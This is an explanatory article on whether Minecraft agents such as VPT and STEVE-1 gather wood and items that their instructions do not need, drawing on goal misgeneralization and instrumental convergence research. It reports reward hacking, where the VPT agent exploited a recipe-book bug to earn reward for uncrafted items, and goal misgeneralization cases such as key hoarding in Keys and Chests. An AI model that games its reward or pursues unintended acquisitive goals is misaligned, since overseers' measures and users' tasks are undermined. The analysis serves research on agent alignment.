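# Resource gathering by Minecraft agents whose goals need no resources

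## Minecraft agents and goals that need no resources

Minecraft is a video game in which players dig up a landscape made of blocks and build things from the pieces. Artificial-intelligence researchers use it as a testing ground, and they have trained programs, called agents, to play it as a person does, by watching the screen and using the keyboard and mouse. Some of these agents take instructions. If a researcher tells one to "look at the sky" while it stands beside a tree, it only has to tilt the view upwards, which requires no wood. But the agent learned the game from recordings of people, who tend to chop down nearby trees early in a game, so it may start chopping the tree instead of looking up.

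In *STEVE-1*, Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) gave their agent eleven instructions, including "chop a tree", "go swimming", "open inventory" and "look at the sky". Chopping wood follows the first instruction, but an agent that chops wood when told to look at the sky is doing *unneeded gathering*, which means collecting, mining or crafting that its goal does not call for. Whether agents do this, and why, matters beyond the game because some researchers expect artificial agents to acquire resources for almost any task. Minecraft is an easy place to look for this tendency because a program can count every log an agent collects.

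### Survival mode and the technology tree

In *MineRL*, a large collection of recorded human play, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) point out that Minecraft has no single objective and players set their own. In *survival mode*, the standard way to play, a player starts at a random spot with nothing and has to gather or craft every item. The player carries items in the *inventory*, a grid of slots that opens as a menu. Monsters come out at night, so players also want shelter and weapons.

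Items depend on one another in a fixed order, called the *technology tree*. Hitting a tree yields logs. The player turns logs into planks, and planks into sticks and a crafting table, which is used to make wooden tools. Wooden tools let the player mine stone, stone tools iron, and iron tools diamond. Every tool in the hierarchy requires wood. Guss and colleagues count 371 items in the hierarchy and estimate that one player would need several hundred hours to complete it.

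Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found that proficient players took a median of 50 seconds to make a crafting table, 2.3 minutes to reach stone tools and more than 20 minutes to reach diamond ones. So a person who starts a survival game with almost any ambitious goal will begin by gathering wood from a tree.

An agent acts twenty times a second, and breaking a log takes about three seconds, so the agent must attack about 60 times in a row. Baker and colleagues put the chance that a naive random player manages this at one in 2 to the power 60, even when it already faces the tree. A log in the inventory is therefore hardly ever an accident. Dirt is weaker evidence of deliberate gathering, because a block breaks in under a second and an agent can pick some up by accident.

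### Agents with and without a goal

An agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to pick its actions. Researchers write it as π(a | o), the probability that the agent takes action a (a key press or a mouse movement) given its observation o (the images on the screen up to now). A *goal-conditioned* policy, π(a | o, g), also takes as input a goal g, which can be a text, an image or a video clip.

*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a player standing in a grassland, axe in hand, with a tree straight ahead. Some players chop the tree and others walk around it to explore. The observation o is the same in both cases, so the goal g has to determine what the player does.

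Most of these agents learn by *behavioural cloning*, which means training a model to predict the action that a recorded player took next. Training minimises the sum of −log π(a | o) over all the recorded moments, a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the player's action a given the observation o. Suppose, for illustration, that chopping is a single action and that recorded players who face a tree chop it seven times in ten. A model that gives chopping the probability p has an average penalty of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.7, so the model learns to chop as often as the players did. Copying such frequencies gives the model its *default behaviour*, which is what it does without any instruction.

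If the same recordings are labelled with goals, "wood" for the chopping moments and "explore" for the others, the best prediction for chopping is close to 1 under "wood" and close to 0 under "explore", and the default tendency to chop disappears. Goal-conditioned cloning is meant to achieve this. It depends on the recordings containing enough cases where the player's goal differs from what the scenery suggests, and recordings of players who stand next to a tree and look at the sky for its own sake are presumably scarce. Where there are too few such cases, an agent may nearly ignore the goal, so that π(a | o, g) stays close to π(a | o). Lifshitz and colleagues observed something like this. Their agent often ignored its instruction and acted on its prior behaviour until they added a run-time correction called classifier-free guidance.

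The agents discussed here differ mainly in what they accept as a goal. OpenAI's VPT takes no goal in its basic form and learned from about 70,000 hours of survival-mode video. STEVE-1 is VPT trained further to follow a short text or a clip of less than a second. GROOT takes a reference video as its instruction and imitates what happens in it. *GROOT-2* (2024) extends that design to accept text as well as video. The agent in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learned, partly by trial and reward, to move about the world and operate the crafting menus. *GROW* (2026) builds its agent on a vision-language model, a network that takes in both pictures and text, and gives the agent only the raw screen image. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (Tang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSTEVE, in which one model plans and chooses the next subtask while another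 carries it out with keyboard and mouse.

If HiSTEVE gathered wood that its goal did not require, the cause could be the planner, which might have put "collect logs" on the list, or the controller, which might have chopped a tree on its way to something else. STEVE-1 has no planner, which rules out the first explanation.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Unneeded gathering most resembles a failure that alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, call *goal misgeneralization*. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, after training in which that goal and the intended one looked alike. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this from incompetence. An agent that gets stuck against a wall in an obstacle course has failed to generalize its abilities,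 while one that crosses the course flawlessly but arrives at the wrong place has kept its abilities and misgeneralized its goal. The paper's definition also requires that the agent be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation.

Most of the demonstrations are small games, and two of them involve collecting a surplus. In the Keys and Chests game from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent in a maze earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys earned nothing and the detour took time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) measures this behavior by counting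 keys. Its test mazes have at most three reachable chests, so an average of more than three keys in the inventory suggests that the agent puts too much weight on keys.

Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid patrolled by monsters, where it could also pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present throughout. In 200-step test episodes, the agent tended to destroy all the monsters and then keep collecting shields at the expense of apples, because it had little experience of the grid without monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which were long enough to include stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

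When Lifshitz and colleagues showed STEVE-1 a clip of someone punching a cow, it sometimes ran to the nearest animal of any kind and punched it. They report that such errors became rarer as they trained the model on more data.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires only behaviour that fits a goal, not an inner representation of the goal or a desire to pursue it. Langosco and colleagues ask for somewhat more. They compare how probable a run of play is if it comes from an agent pursuing some reward, p_agt, with how probable it is if it comes from a "device", a mechanism that optimises nothing, p_dev. They speak of goal misgeneralization only when p_agt is larger and the intended reward is low. Their definition therefore separates a drive to gather resources from a habit of gathering them, which Shah and colleagues' does not. They could check this in a small grid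 world, but the comparison would be far harder in a game like Minecraft.

### Three kinds of goal

"Needs no resources" covers several situations, and they do not test the same thing.

Of the eleven short instructions for STEVE-1, five clearly require no items: "look at the sky", "go swimming", "go underwater", "go explore" and "open inventory". Any logs the agent collects under these instructions are unnecessary for the goal. "Dig as far as possible" is less clear-cut. It doesn't require dirt, but digging produces it, so it would be unreasonable to count the dirt against the agent.

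Other goals do use items, but the experimenter puts these *starting materials* in the agent's inventory at the outset, so it can build or craft straight away. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) sets up many of its benchmark tasks this way. For "decorate the cave", the agent starts with items including ten torches, ten poppies, two item frames and five flower pots. For crafting tasks, the benchmark deliberately supplies more than the recipe needs. Gathering would be redundant here, though it is a subtler mistake than chopping wood when the goal is to look at the sky, because these tasks do use materials. An agent that has never learned to check its inventory might go out for wood it already has.

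*Fuzzy tasks* have no programmed measure of success, so people have to judge the result. The BASALT competitions consisted of tasks like these. Gathering may improve the result without being required, and two sensible judges could disagree about whether an extra trip for flowers was useful or a waste of time. Decorating the cave is a fuzzy task that also comes with materials supplied, so the categories overlap. Evidence of unneeded gathering is strongest in tasks where items would be of no use under any reading of the instruction.

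### What gathering would show

*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with quite different final goals might share some instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) credits it chiefly to Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). An agent's final goal is what it values for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are whatever helps it get there. Money, energy and raw materials help with very many final goals, from curing a disease to winning at chess. An observer could therefore predict that agents might seek resources without knowing what any of them wants. The strength of this prediction is disputed. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow that if an agent's desires were picked at random, it would be biased towards some choices but not certain to make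 any of them.

Goals that need no resources help distinguish explanations for gathering that otherwise predict the same behavior. An agent told to build a house from scratch may gather wood because it is obeying, repeating what players usually do, reasoning about means and ends, or pursuing wood for its own sake. If the instruction is instead to "look at the sky", obedience no longer explains the gathering. Means-and-ends reasoning mostly doesn't either, because planks don't help an agent see the sky, barring some roundabout benefit such as surviving the night. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis concerns resources that raise the chance of reaching the goal, so unneeded gathering in this case would be poor evidence for it, even though it would look like acquisitiveness. The remaining explanations are a default carried over from training, or acquisition as an end in itself.

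A direct test of unneeded gathering would run the same agent under many goals that need no resources, count what it collected, and compare the counts with those of an *unconditional agent*, the same kind of agent run with no instruction. A comparable benchmark exists for language-model agents. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how often they take shortcuts that are instrumentally useful but violate their instructions, under conditions that vary in how useful the shortcut is, among other things. A search of research preprints turned up no Minecraft study devoted to unneeded gathering, so the evidence comes mostly from measurements that researchers made while studying something else.

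To show that STEVE-1 was steerable, Lifshitz and colleagues recorded the logs, seeds and dirt in its inventory under each of their instructions. Those counts are the closest thing to direct evidence of whether an agent gathers resources its goal doesn't need. Their automatic success measure is much less useful because it compares the instruction with the video and keeps only the closest match in the episode. An agent that looked up once and spent the rest of its two and a half minutes cutting down trees could score well on "look at the sky".

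In the MCU benchmark, a vision-language model watches each video and scores it from 0 to 1 on several criteria, including "action control", which means avoiding unrelated or unnecessary actions. Its action control scores correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.76). GROOT averaged 0.38 over the easy versions of six tasks, between "poor" and "fair". The score doesn't distinguish between kinds of unnecessary action, so a low one could mean chopping trees or walking in circles. One of the six tasks was to sleep in a bed. In the harder version, with the agent and bed inside a house, GROOT sometimes used a chest in the room instead, and sometimes walked out of the door. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GROOT had not learned to sleep in a bed robustly. Using the chest could also be read as resource seeking, since players store their belongings in chests, but walking out of the house supports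 their conclusion.

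## How gathering and crafting become the default

STEVE-1 is a retrained version of VPT, so its default behaviour began in VPT's training. OpenAI built VPT in stages, and each stage added to the gathering. OpenAI first trained a basic model to imitate gameplay in web videos, then made more specialised versions, some by further imitation and some by trial and error with a numerical reward.

### The videos

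Baker and colleagues found footage by searching the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners", "minecraft how to start a new survival world" and "minecraft survival let's play episode 1". The searches returned about 270,000 hours of video. Many of these videos presumably show the start of a survival game, when players usually gather wood.

The researchers kept only clean footage of survival mode. Paid workers labelled 8,800 still images, and a classifier trained on those labels identified segments to discard, such as those showing a streamer's face or another game mode. About 70,000 hours remained. The filter discarded *creative mode*, in which players have an unlimited supply of blocks and can build without gathering anything, so it removed much of the footage of people pursuing goals without first collecting resources. The researchers filtered the footage for simplicity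 and to save computing power, and they thought that a large enough model trained on the mixed footage would probably do well too.

The videos don't record which keys the players pressed. The researchers hired contractors to play while software logged every key press and mouse movement, then trained a second model to infer the actions from the footage. After training on 1,962 hours of these recordings, the model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. The researchers ran it over the web videos to estimate the action in every frame, which gave them the data they needed for behavioural cloning.

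Human players neither press a key nor move the mouse in 35% of frames. Early versions of the model did nothing far more often, sometimes in over 95% of frames, so the researchers deleted the idle frames from the training data. This raised all the crafting rates. It also matters for goals like looking at the sky, because it removed most of the time players spent standing still to watch a sunset but kept all the time they spent hitting trees.

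### What the basic model does

Baker and colleagues ran the basic model in fresh survival worlds and averaged its statistics over 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes each. It learned early in training to chop down trees, and it could turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table. It made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, while the contractors made 5.44. It also made some sticks, but never wooden tools.

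It also picked flowers and made dyes from them, ate berries and mushrooms, hunted animals, killed zombies at night, and took rare items from chests in villages. It crossed rough terrain, swam, and climbed by repeatedly jumping and placing a block under itself. Much of this is also acquiring items, but swimming and walking are not, so an agent told to "go swimming" is being asked to do something it already does by default.

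The low crafting rate could mean that the model seldom starts to gather or craft, or that it often starts and fails. Even a small chance of stopping at each step makes failure likely. For example, if a model facing a tree continues the attack with probability 0.98 at each step, it will complete the 60 or so attacks that a log takes only about 30% of the time (0.98 to the power 60). Some direct evidence also suggests that skill was the problem. A model with a seventh as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) made a few wooden tools, which the large one never did. Baker and colleagues think it plausible that the larger models had learned to rely on visual quirks of the web videos and so played worse in the actual game. More footage also helped. Models trained on 5,000 hours or less made no crafting tables, and log collection rose with the amount of data.

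### Copying the first minutes of a game

The researchers then continued the copying on narrower sets of recordings, a step called *fine-tuning*. For the first set, they selected web videos whose descriptions contained phrases like "episode 1", "new world" or "from scratch", and kept the first five minutes of each, which came to about 3,000 hours, or 4% of the footage. The resulting *early-game model* showed no new skills, but it collected 4.3 times as many logs as the basic model and made 6.1 times as many planks and 2.5 times as many crafting tables.

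The second set was much smaller, about 420 hours, but had a much larger effect. Contractors had ten minutes to build a simple house in a new world out of wood, dirt and sand. Many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then a set of stone tools before they gathered any building material. The model fine-tuned on these recordings collected 7 times as many logs as the basic model, and made 59 times as many planks and 213 times as many crafting tables. It also made wooden and stone tools, and raided villages more often.

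Multiplying 0.19 by 213 gives about 40 tables an hour, seven times the contractors' rate, so it is safer to take the figure of 213 as a sign of how rare tables were before than as a measure of how many the new model made. If logs rose 7-fold and planks 59-fold, planks per log rose about 8-fold, which means the basic model had been leaving most of its logs unused. It had learned the first step of the usual opening, gathering logs, much better than the second, crafting planks.

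VPT takes no instructions, apart from a preliminary experiment with text, so nobody asked the fine-tuned model for a house. It gathered and crafted because the people in its training recordings did so when they started in a new world with an empty inventory. Researchers start most of their tests in the same conditions.

### A reward for items

For the last stage, Baker and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent plays by trial and error and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The task was to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, starting from nothing. An agent rewarded only for the pickaxe would almost never receive a reward, so the researchers also rewarded the items on the way to it. They worked backwards through the technology tree from the pickaxe to estimate how many of each item a player would gather, and rewarded each item up to that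 number.

| Group | Items rewarded, with the number that counts | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 8 logs, 20 planks, 16 sticks, 1 crafting table, 1 wooden pickaxe, 11 cobblestone, 1 stone pickaxe, 1 furnace | 8 |
| Coal | 5 coal, 16 torches | 4 |
| Iron | 3 iron ore, 3 iron ingots, 1 iron pickaxe | 12 |
| Diamond | diamonds and diamond pickaxes | no limit |

Each kind of item in the first group is worth 1 point in total, each kind in the coal group 2 and each kind in the iron group 4. The researchers split each kind's points evenly among its items, so that a log earns 1/8 and a plank 1/20, because they worried that the agent would otherwise pile up planks and neglect the crafting table. An agent that collects everything before diamond earns 8 + 4 + 12 = 24 points. Each diamond earns 8/3 and each diamond pickaxe 8, so the first pickaxe and its three diamonds add 16 more.

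The agent earns all of these points by obtaining items. It earns nothing for exploring, building, or standing still when it has all it needs. It also has no input from which it could learn that the task has changed and items are no longer wanted. The researchers mention that they could have added a task signal, as earlier work had done, but this experiment had only one task.

The designers see a log as a means to a pickaxe, but training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per action. At twenty actions a second, a reward one minute away counts for about 30% of its full value (0.999 to the power 1,200), and one ten minutes away counts for almost nothing. So at the start of an episode, training reinforces chopping because of the rewards for the log itself (an eighth of a point) and for the planks, sticks and table that soon follow, and hardly at all because of the reward for the diamond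 pickaxe.

The reward includes a small incentive to stockpile. All the rewarded items together require 5 logs, but the reward counts up to 8, since a player might want spare wood for fuel or another table. The agent rarely collected the spare logs, though they would have earned it 3/8 of a point. A diamond is worth 21 times as much as a log, and chopping a fourth or fifth tree takes time away from working underground. So reinforcement learning on this reward produced an agent that moves up the technology tree quickly rather than one that gathers whatever it can.

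After about 1.4 million episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. The rates for human players with the same objective were 57%, 15% and 12%. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which studies the agent's inner workings, reports that its reinforcement learning took more than 230,000 hours of game time and describes its behaviour as very consistent.

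### Holding the agent near its old behaviour

The result depended on the agent first learning by copying videos. An agent that started from random behaviour never learned to collect logs reliably. Even the early-game model got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables when the reward alone guided its further training. The researchers suspect that while it was improving at those, it lost other skills learned from the videos before they could earn any reward.

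Their remedy was a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained model, which they kept frozen for comparison. If π_pt is the frozen policy and π_θ the one in training, the penalty is

ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ) = ρ · Σ π_pt(a | o) · log [ π_pt(a | o) / π_θ(a | o) ],

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. The KL term, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate. Take again a pretrained model that chops a nearby tree with probability 0.7. If the new policy chops with probability 0.95, the KL term is 0.32. If it chops with probability 0.1, the term is 1.03. Training can change the habit in either direction, but only where the gain in reward is worth the penalty. In situations where the reward favours no action over another, the cheapest policy is the old one.

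The weight ρ starts at 0.2 and is multiplied by 0.9995 after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.03. This protects the old behaviour well at first and much less by the end, when the agent can depart from the videos wherever doing so earns more reward. The final agent has both the players' habit of gathering and long training that rewarded it for gathering well.

### Reward for items the agent had not made

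*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems found solutions that surprised their makers, reports that during this training the agent discovered a bug in the game's recipe book, a menu that lets players click on an item to craft it. If a player clicks and closes the inventory before the ingredients have moved into place, the item appears in the inventory although nobody has crafted it. The player can't use it, and no materials are used up. But the reward function counted it as a new item, so the agent got the reward for a crafting table without having one on which to make a pickaxe.

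This happened when reinforcement learning started from the basic model, but not when it started from the early-game model. The researchers hypothesize that the early-game model already had a strong enough tendency to craft properly. An agent that regularly makes real tables later earns much more reward from the tools that follow, so the trick reduces its total reward in the long run.

The two accounts of the failed run differ. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained from the basic model failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe, and that the researchers blamed the glitch. In the original paper, an agent trained from the basic model got as far as mining iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe. Baker and colleagues suggest it stopped there because the basic model was so unlikely to smelt an iron ingot. The accounts may describe different runs, or the glitch may have hampered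 the agent without stopping it.

In either case, the glitch is a reason not to read too much purpose into the gathering. A phantom table is useless to an agent that collects things to use them. Training reinforced the arrival of an item in the inventory, which normally coincides with having something useful.

### What later agents inherit

An agent built on VPT can inherit these tendencies from its starting weights and from the recordings its makers use to retrain it, and STEVE-1 did both. Lifshitz and colleagues started from VPT and retrained it on 54 million frames, about 750 hours. Some 540 of those hours came from OpenAI's contractors, whose assignments included building houses and obtaining a diamond pickaxe. The other 210 hours were gameplay by various VPT agents, which the researchers varied by switching between agents, clearing their memory and turning them to face a new direction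 at random. They also deleted the idle frames, as OpenAI had done.

The recordings from which STEVE-1 learned to follow goals consist largely of people gathering materials for a house or a pickaxe, and of gameplay generated by models that had learned from such people. How much the diamond-pickaxe reward influences an agent depends on which version of VPT it starts from. The basic model was trained only on the videos, while the final version was also trained for 1.4 million episodes with rewards for items.

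Researchers who train Minecraft agents from scratch often use a similar reward. DreamerV3, the agent in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), earned a reward the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items, from the log to the diamond. It needed several logs to make any progress, but only the first earned a reward, so it had to learn that extra wood is useful. That is closer to gathering as a means than VPT's reward for each item collected. In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026), where the task is to make an iron pickaxe, the agents earn a fixed number of points for each of twelve events, up to a limit for each event and a total of 140 points. Four logs are worth 4 points and the pickaxe 30. Opening the crafting table, worth 3 points, is the only event that doesn't produce an item.

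Gathering and crafting by default is fine for an agent whose only job is to make a pickaxe, but it becomes a problem when somebody reuses the weights for an agent that is supposed to follow other instructions.

### Training on a long list of goals

A different kind of reinforcement learning gives the agent a goal in each episode and rewards it only for reaching that goal. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) do this in Craftax, a simplified survival game with trees, stone, iron and diamonds. They wrote 136 goals for the smaller version of the game and 512 for the full one.

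Fewer than half of the goals in such lists are to obtain items, even though items are easy to check. In the smaller version, 60 of the 136 goals (44%) are to hold a certain number of some item or to own a certain tool. In the full game, it is 215 of 512 (42%), counting armour. Most of the others are to stand next to something, such as grass, water, a cow or a zombie. Eight goals in the smaller version are to stand beside a crafting table or a furnace, which the agent normally has to build first. Counting these, exactly half of the goals in that version involve acquisition.

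The item goals also differ from VPT's reward in requiring exact amounts for small quantities, which matters more than how many goals there are. An agent that holds five pieces of wood has not met the goal of holding four. When an agent completes a goal, it gets a new one in the same world with the same inventory, so an agent with nine pieces of wood would have to get rid of some if the next goal were to hold two. Collecting extra items along the way doesn't help either, because the agent earns reward only for the current goal, and discounting makes a slow success worth less than a quick one. Chopping a tree on the way to a cow therefore wastes time, whereas VPT's agent earned an eighth of a point for it.

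One would therefore expect agents trained like this to do less unneeded gathering than agents descended from VPT. The published results can't confirm this, because Matthews and colleagues report how often the agent reached each goal but not what it picked up on the way. In the smaller game, their agent succeeded essentially every time at standing next to a tree and 98% of the time at holding nine pieces of wood, so it can evidently do both when asked.

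### How acquisitive the default is

How much the agent gathers and crafts depends on its version. The basic model chops trees but leaves most of the wood uncrafted, and it spends part of its time on things that yield nothing. Its gathering rates are low partly because it is clumsy, so they probably understate how often it tries to gather. The version trained on house-building is considerably more inclined to gather. The version trained on the diamond-pickaxe reward does little besides gather and craft, though it pursues the next item in the tech tree and does not hoard.

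Logs are a better measure of unneeded gathering than crafting tables, because the basic model already collects logs and every later stage of training increased the number. The basic model makes 0.19 crafting tables an hour, so it would make one in fewer than 1 in 100 episodes of two and a half minutes, the length that Lifshitz and colleagues used for STEVE-1. A lack of tables in such a test would therefore be almost no evidence about the effect of an instruction.

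## How an instruction competes with the default

An agent that learned to play Minecraft by copying people assigns a probability to every action even without an instruction. An instruction works only if it shifts those probabilities enough to change what the agent does. When OpenAI first tried to steer VPT with words, the probabilities shifted only slightly.

### Spoken commentary as an instruction

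People who film themselves playing often talk, and sometimes they announce what they are about to do. Baker and colleagues used this commentary in place of instructions. They took about 17,000 hours of footage with closed captions, cut it into 30-second chunks, and converted each chunk's captions into a *text embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents what the words mean. Then they trained a mid-sized VPT model on the chunks, with the embedding as an extra input. To test it, they replaced the captions with sentences such as "I'm going to explore" and ran 1,000 five-minute episodes with each.

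The agent travelled farther when given a sentence about exploring or finding water, and it collected more wood, seeds or dirt when the sentence named them. But the researchers could not get it to hunt or gather flowers, and after watching videos of its play they doubted that "I'm going to make a house" brought it any closer to building one.

The agent did worse at crafting. The researchers gave it an open crafting window and various materials, then asked for a particular item. The request made no significant difference to what it crafted. When they asked for a wooden pickaxe but it had the materials for a stone one, which is stronger, it often made the stone one. They concluded that the agent was mostly doing what human players would probably do next with those materials. Early in the game, players gather resources and make increasingly strong tools in a fairly fixed order, so players who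 already have stone presumably seldom make a wooden pickaxe.

The agent ended up with a stone pickaxe, a better tool than the researchers had requested. Because the stone pickaxe is also the usual next step, the test doesn't show whether the agent prefers better equipment. The researchers' explanation doesn't require such a preference.

Captions are also a weak training signal. One caption covers 600 actions, many of them unrelated to it, and players talk about other things too. Even when a player announces a plan, the scene usually already suggests it. If a player says "let's get some wood" in front of a tree, the model could have predicted the chopping from the picture alone, so the caption adds little information.

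### How STEVE-1 gets its goals

Lifshitz and colleagues took STEVE-1's goals from the footage itself, using MineCLIP, an existing model trained on Minecraft videos and their transcripts. MineCLIP turns a clip of 16 frames (less than a second) or a piece of text into an embedding, and a clip's embedding is similar to that of a text describing it. Each goal is the embedding of a clip. STEVE-1's network adds a transformed version of the goal to its representation of each frame before it predicts the next action.

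The researchers then labelled recordings of play with goals by *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a moment the player later reached as if it had been the player's goal. In each stretch of 640 steps (32 seconds), they jumped ahead by a random 15 to 200 steps, marked that point as a goal, and repeated this until the end. They labelled each step with the embedding of the clip at the next mark. The model then learns to predict the player's actions from the screen and this label. Since 32 seconds contain about six goals, the model also learns to change course when its goal changes.

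When a user types "look at the sky" instead of supplying a clip, a second, smaller network converts the text's embedding into the embedding of a clip that would fit it. Lifshitz and colleagues trained this network on 2,000 clips they had described by hand and 50,000 text-clip pairs they had matched automatically. STEVE-1 often did better when they gave it a clip directly, which suggests that the conversion loses some of the meaning.

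STEVE-1 follows clips quite literally. When the goal clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, the agent avoided breaking blocks. Many of the automatically matched clips had this flaw, so the researchers replaced each one with footage from eight steps later. The clip for building a tower showed one made of logs, so the agent sometimes gathered logs before building a small tower, even though the user might have been happy with dirt.

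### What the player did before looking up

Hindsight relabelling treats everything in a stretch of play as a step towards the goal at its end. If a player chops a tree for six seconds and then glances at the sky, and the stretch happens to end on the glance, the chopping gets the label for looking at the sky. STEVE-1 may therefore learn to chop trees as part of looking up.

The procedure allows this. A stretch can last 200 steps and a log takes about 60, so one stretch has room for three logs. With jumps spread evenly between 15 and 200 steps, about four-fifths of the labelled steps come more than a second before the goal moment, and about half more than three seconds before. A player can look up in a fraction of a second, so most of the steps labelled with a brief glance at the sky show whatever the player was doing beforehand.

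Lifshitz and colleagues found some evidence that distant labels hurt performance. When they varied the maximum jump from 100 to 400 steps, performance peaked at around 200 and then fell. They attribute the fall to noise, since what a player does long before reaching a goal has less to do with the goal. But they measured this with tasks such as collecting items, so the result doesn't show what happens when the goal is the sky.

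The inference goes wrong in supposing that these labels teach the agent to chop *more* when its goal is the sky. Players also chop before they walk off, dig, or fight a cow, so chopping appears under many labels. What matters is whether it is more common before a look at the sky than in general. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives

π(a | o, g) = π(a | o) · r(a), where r(a) = P(g | o, a) / P(g | o).

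r(a) is how often players reached goal g after taking action a, divided by how often they reached it from the same situation overall. If players who are chopping are less likely than others to look at the sky within the next few seconds, r is below 1 for chopping, and an instruction to look at the sky makes chopping less likely. The sloppy labels push r closer to 1, which weakens the instruction's effect but doesn't reverse it.

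An agent could learn to chop trees when told to look up if chopping often led to looking up in its training data. That might happen because players tilt the view upwards to reach the higher logs of a trunk. But those clips would mostly show bark and leaves, and MineCLIP may well separate them from open sky. When Lifshitz and colleagues asked a version of STEVE-1 trained on less data to look up and punch a tree, it often looked up and punched the air, so it evidently did not associate looking up very closely with trees.

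The random turns in the footage from VPT agents also help separate an agent's goal from its surroundings. They came about once every 750 steps, or some 20,000 times in all. An agent walking up to a tree might suddenly face a lake and switch tasks. The researchers expected these switches to make STEVE-1 easier to steer.

### Guidance

The correction that Lifshitz and colleagues added because STEVE-1 often ignored its goals, *classifier-free guidance*, comes from image generators and works while the agent is playing. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the goal and one without it. Each prediction consists of *logits*, scores that the network converts into probabilities by exponentiating them and scaling the results to add up to 1. The agent then acts on a combination of the two:

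logits = (1 + λ) · (logits with the goal) − λ · (logits without the goal).

With λ = 0 this is the ordinary prediction with the goal. A larger λ exaggerates whatever difference the goal makes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent stands in front of a tree. Without an instruction, it attacks the tree with probability 0.6 and looks up with probability 0.1. When told to look at the sky, it attacks with probability 0.45 and looks up with probability 0.3. The instruction has tripled the chance of looking up, but the agent is still more likely to attack the tree.

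Combining the logits multiplies each probability by the ratio of the two predictions, raised to the power λ, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At λ = 1, attacking gets 0.45 × (0.45 / 0.6) = 0.34, looking up gets 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.1) = 0.9, and everything else gets 0.25 × (0.25 / 0.3) = 0.21. These add up to 1.45, so the chance of looking up is 0.9 / 1.45, or about 62%.

| Action | No instruction | Instruction, λ = 0 | Instruction, λ = 1 | Instruction, λ = 6 |
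|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the tree | 60% | 45% | 23% | under 0.1% |
| Look up | 10% | 30% | 62% | 99.9% |
| Something else | 30% | 25% | 14% | under 0.1% |

Lifshitz and colleagues got the best results in collecting wood and dirt with λ between about 5 and 7, and worse results at higher values. With λ tuned for each task, STEVE-1 collected 15 times as much wood, 7.5 times as much dirt and 23 times as many seeds as it did at λ = 0, and travelled 1.7 times as far.

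At λ = 0, an agent asked for wood collected a fifteenth of what it could, so it was mostly doing something other than chopping trees. Lifshitz and colleagues describe VPT's default behavior as running around and exploring, which fits the much smaller gain in distance than in wood. When STEVE-1 ignores its instruction, it probably spends more time wandering than gathering.

All these measurements come from goals that called for the thing being counted. The researchers did not publish a comparison of different values of λ under an instruction such as "look at the sky", so they haven't shown directly that guidance reduces unneeded gathering. The formula implies that it should, as do the item counts at fixed λ values of 6 and 7, where STEVE-1 gathered less of an item under unrelated instructions than VPT did with no instruction.

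### Does guidance remove the default?

Guidance outweighs the default but leaves it in place. Substituting the expression with r(a) into the guidance formula gives

guided probability of a ∝ π(a | o) · r(a)^(1+λ).

The default probability π(a | o) stays in the product whatever the value of λ. Increasing λ raises only the power of r, the evidence from the instruction. If one action is six times as likely as another by default, the instruction has to outweigh that factor of six to make the other action more likely.

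So guidance depends on how much the goal already changes the agent's action probabilities. Suppose the labels were so noisy that "look at the sky" only lowered the chance of attacking the tree from 0.6 to 0.58 and raised that of looking up from 0.1 to 0.12. Even at λ = 6, the agent would attack the tree 42% of the time and look up 32% of the time. If the goal made no difference, no value of λ would help. If the model had accidentally learned in training to associate some kind of gathering with a goal, guidance would exaggerate that association too.

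Lifshitz and colleagues kept the default on purpose. They left out the goal in 10% of training cases so that the same network could also make the prediction without a goal, which the formula needs. A version that always received its goal did slightly better on a few measures at λ = 0, but it couldn't use guidance, and the version trained with omissions collected two to three times as many items at λ = 3. Of the starting points they compared for STEVE-1, the VPT model trained with rewards for items generally did best, notably at crafting and chopping trees. A strong default tendency to collect items evidently doesn't stop an agent from following requests to gather. The comparison included travelling, which needs no items, but for that task they measured the distance covered, not what the agent picked up on the way.

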